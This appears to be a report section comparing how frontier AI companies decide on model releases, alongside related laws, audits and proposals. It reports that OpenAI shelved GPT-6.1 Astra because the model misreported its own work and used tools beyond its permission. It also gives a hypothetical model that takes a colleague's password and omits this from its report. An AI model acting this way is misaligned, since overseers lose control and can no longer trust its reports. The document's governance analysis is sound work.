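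Neither would help if the executive never heard of the problem. The maker of the hospital risk score could have named someone for every part of its product without anyone comparing how sick Black and white patients were. A duty to take reasonable steps might have prompted that comparison, but only if people in the industry already considered it a normal check.

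## Who sets the limits and who can stop a release at frontier AI companies

No regulator vets the people who decide whether to release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems), though British regulators do vet the executives who run a bank's computer systems. The companies that build frontier models have mostly written their own safety frameworks, which describe what would make a model dangerous, what safeguards it would then need and who decides whether to go ahead.

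Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar ones within months. All three focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or speeding up AI research beyond people's ability to supervise it. They largely leave out everyday harms, so their thresholds would probably not have stopped the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT overly flattering.

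### Who decides under each framework

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company, with no person named |
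| Who judges the evidence | Internal experts, then the chief executive and the officer | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer | The chief executive or a delegate | The "appropriate" governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Trust must approve in one situation, described below | The board | Not specified |
| What the board sees | Each Risk Report, the internal criticism of it and the decision, after executives have approved it | Whatever its safety committee asks for | Not specified |

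Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Company specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. Both must approve, but the policy has no procedure for handling a disagreement.

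Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve a report only if an argument about "marginal risk" plays a major role in it. For example, if Claude could help an amateur make a chemical weapon but a rival's model already did so, Anthropic might argue that releasing Claude would add little to the danger. This check depends on executives being frank about their reasoning, because they don't need the board's approval if they conclude that the danger is low regardless of rival models.

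The directors also have a lot to read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to one danger, that models will work against their operators' intentions. It has a section on its own limitations, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. The report is more useful than the single paragraph TSB's board relied on, but directors who are not specialists will still depend heavily on the summary.

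The Trust's main power is to appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and have the support of a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could therefore combine against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. One dissenting founder could prevent this, so the Trust would be hard to dissolve over a minor disagreement. The temptation to dissolve it has grown since Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, because a long delay could now lower the share price.

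Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's thresholds allowed it. This is a clearer veto than Anthropic's Trust has, although no public account describes the committee using it.

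Google DeepMind's framework allows a model's general release only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. It doesn't identify who must answer for that finding, so an outsider who wanted to question a decision would not know whom to ask.

None of these arrangements matches the independent technical authority that investigators recommended for NASA. Anthropic's officer can withhold approval, which OpenAI's testers could not do in April 2025, but Anthropic's policy gives the officer no separate budget and no reporting line outside company management.

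### How much judgement a threshold leaves

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. The threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with an industry that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the industry would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Staff cannot measure such a figure directly, so they have to estimate it and then estimate how much of the change AI caused.

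In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI can greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress slow and the overall pace stays level. Suppose the gain without AI would have fallen to threefold a year, and AI restores it to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. This makes sense if the purpose is to detect self-reinforcing progress, but AI could account for half of Anthropic's progress without triggering the stricter rules.

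Anthropic had already revised the definition in April, and in May it changed a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in its public change log that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier research threshold, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

This resembles the way NASA kept widening its idea of acceptable O-ring damage. An important difference is that Anthropic publishes each revision and its reasons, and some of the revisions also make the definition more precise. However, the people a threshold would restrict are the ones who propose changes to it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests.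 Anthropic did not have to convince a regulator, though one might well have accepted this explanation.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards in place. However, the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed temporary measures that reduced the risk to acceptable levels while the company prepared the full safeguards.

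Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with narrower ones. Anthropic now undertakes to delay a model in two situations, both of which involve models that cross the research threshold:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
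- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then wait until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing dangerous models but did not promise to continue, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Some press accounts simplified this, such as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, which reported that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

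Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, gives three reasons for it. First, tests did not clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence agencies.

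TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that if a careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument if rivals would carry on regardless and Anthropic's presence makes the industry safer. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could already relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

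The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them would make future agreements harder. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to break its word. In a second article, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". TuttoTech mentions the worry that risk may now rise gradually without ever reaching a point that sets off an alarm.

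Later events count partly in Anthropic's favour. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits what people intend). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the announcement, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied by January. The site also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

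So withdrawing the pledge did not mean that Anthropic would never stop. Losing six weeks is also a real disadvantage in an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders could not have required the delay and cannot extend it.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

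Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. The fullest summary of that interview is in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas:

- **Honesty about its work.** It did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done.
- **Staying within its permission.** It went ahead with tasks without asking first, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe.

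The model had also improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness". Jain said developers have to balance keeping a model within its limits against making it persist when it meets an obstacle. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a customer database by the evening, but it can't open one of the files. A lazy model gives up, a good one asks for access, and an overreaching one finds a colleague's password, finishes the job and leaves the password out of its report. If developers reward only finished jobs, the overreaching model will score best. OpenAI has not explained how the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra arose, so this kind of reward is only one possible cause.

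Jain gave the main findings on the record, and OpenAI confirmed the decision. The reports do not name a source for the claims that the launch was only days or weeks away and that the model tried to use outside tools unsafely.

The Free Press Journal notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations, and OpenAI has published no scores for them. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders don't know the pass mark, so they can't tell whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

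It is also unclear who made the decision. Reporter.gr attributes it to "the company". Jain explained it in public, but no account identifies Jain as the decision-maker. Under the April 2025 framework, the decision would have belonged to Sam Altman or his delegate, and the board's committee could have imposed it. The reports don't mention the committee or the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also didn't disclose who had approved the ChatGPT update of April 2025, although a company has less reason to hide who made a cautious decision like this one.

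The decision is still the best evidence so far that OpenAI has kept its May 2025 promise to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. It was embarrassing because it came the day before the company's annual developer conference, but it may have hurt the company less than it seemed. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month and two further models the week before, and expected to release more soon. Customers had plenty to buy in the meantime. One decision made under intense public scrutiny also doesn't show what OpenAI would do with its only new product in a year with less scrutiny.

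A developer that refuses to release a model can still use it internally. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. Models that can use outside tools may cause harm during training and testing, before any launch review. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and in late September it temporarily halted training of its top models on tasks involving external tools. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models had acted outside the limits set for them.

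### What the law requires, and of whom

All these decisions were voluntary. Several laws now regulate how AI developers make them, though mostly by requiring a company to have a procedure and follow it.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance | Providers of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | A quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff | Providers of high-risk systems |
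| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Clear responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks | Companies that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers | Large frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Large frontier developers |

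Articles 9 and 17 apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who gets public benefits. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Article 9 comes closest to regulating the choice of a metric, because it requires metrics to suit the system's intended purpose. If the maker of the hospital risk score had sold it to a European health authority, a regulator could have argued that accuracy in predicting cost was the wrong test for a tool meant to find the sickest patients. But the maker would still have chosen the metric, and someone at the regulator would have had to notice the problem. A fixed threshold prevents a company from lowering the pass mark after a disappointing result, though it doesn't ensure that the company is measuring the right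 thing.

The accountability framework in Article 17 resembles a British bank's responsibilities map. But a British regulator can fine the manager named on the map, whereas fines under the EU Act fall on the provider, which is normally a company. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A separate part of the Act, on general-purpose AI, covers most frontier models. Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with this part. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to decide who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance, and to give these people enough money and information. A company that signs can't leave all four tasks to the team that builds the model, but it still chooses who does them and can reassign those people.

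California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow these procedures. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That maximum is about 0.001% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. Embarrassment and the cost of litigation are probably stronger deterrents than the penalty.

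The law makes published promises harder for companies to ignore, but companies can choose which promises to put in the document it covers. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Readers need both documents to distinguish what the company must do from what it intends to do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. Under California's approach, which lacks them, the state relies largely on what developers disclose and whistleblowers reveal. How much an audit adds will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see.

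The EU, Californian and New York laws place duties on companies, and none of them creates a personal penalty for an executive who approves an unsafe model. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, suggests a precedent that could help create one, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals. The act requires managers of public companies to assess their financial controls and, in many cases, have auditors verify them. The article proposes similar rules for critical AI safety controls. Sarbanes-Oxley also makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts, and wilfully making a false certification is a crime. An equivalent for AI would identify, before anything went wrong, who had vouched for a model.

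### Voluntary standards and the prospects for a federal law

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face criticism but no penalty under the accord.

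The AI Risk Management Framework, a general standard from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to document who is responsible for AI risks and to make senior leaders responsible for decisions about them. NIST does not certify companies or punish them. ISO 42001, a general international standard, calls for much the same, along with internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside body can certify that a company meets it. The certificate shows that the company has a system for making decisions, but it is little evidence that its people chose a sensible metric.

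Such standards can gain legal weight indirectly. California's law, for example, requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei urges Congress to go further and pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of development. Under the proposal, the government could block models it considered unsafe, and a powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker.

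Critics disagree about whether this would give the government too much power or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written nothing about how to control the officials who could block a model. He also said that a law aimed only at the leading companies would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Congressman Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that people cannot control. Le Pogam's point about officials deserves an answer, because regulators can make mistakes or act politically. The usual answer is to make them publish their reasons and allow appeals, which companies rarely do when they block their own releases.

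A strong federal AI law looks difficult to pass for now. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the Democrats' gains in November, but Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67. Wiblin sees better chances for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress.

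### Internal auditors, board committees and outsiders

A company's own staff are well placed to check a model because they have access every day and can raise a problem before release. They may also spot flaws that an outsider would miss because they have run the same tests many times. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches and updates the board on these breach reports every quarter. But internal reviewers work for the managers whose decisions they check, as NASA's safety staff did. At Anthropic they may also own shares, so even a conscientious reviewer could lose money from a delay. NPR puts employees' combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion.

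Unlike reviewers, a board committee has the authority to demand documents, overrule the chief executive and, through the full board, dismiss him. Boeing's shareholders were able to sue its directors partly because the board had no such committee for aircraft safety. But directors work part-time and learn most of what they know from executives, and a committee without anyone who understands AI testing may approve whatever it receives. The committee needs its own specialists or an auditor who reports to it directly.

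In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for outside auditors, who could see confidential material and publish conclusions others could rely on, as financial auditors do. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some safety details secret and the public could not interpret many of the others.

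The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models. They would also cover social harms such as addiction to AI, which the companies' frameworks mostly leave out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits in four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. They recommend that the leading developers soon adopt the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and examine risks across the company. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

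Their most useful recommendation on metrics is that auditors should be able to define their own, instead of only confirming results on measures the company chose. An independent test of the hospital risk score missed the score's fault because the testers used the same target as the maker.

Outside auditors may not be independent in practice. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, it can look for a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from an AI company. They also want an official body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees accountants in the United States. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, but their proposals would restrict such organisations too. An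 audit can also become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their systems so often.

Anthropic has begun to experiment with outside scrutiny. The Korea Times reports that the company gave six external researchers the same access to its systems as employees, and plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years on a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent assessment. The money may relieve a shortage of qualified assessors, but it could also make some of them depend on a company they might later have to criticise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

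Anthropic's own policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report in only two cases. One is when the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, and the other is when the Trust asks for a review. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and are free to publish criticism. These are good safeguards, but the timing weakens them. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision.

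Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report. A review would have to come even earlier, before the two executives decide, to influence a release. Reviewing at that stage might add a month, which is less than the delay Anthropic chose in November.
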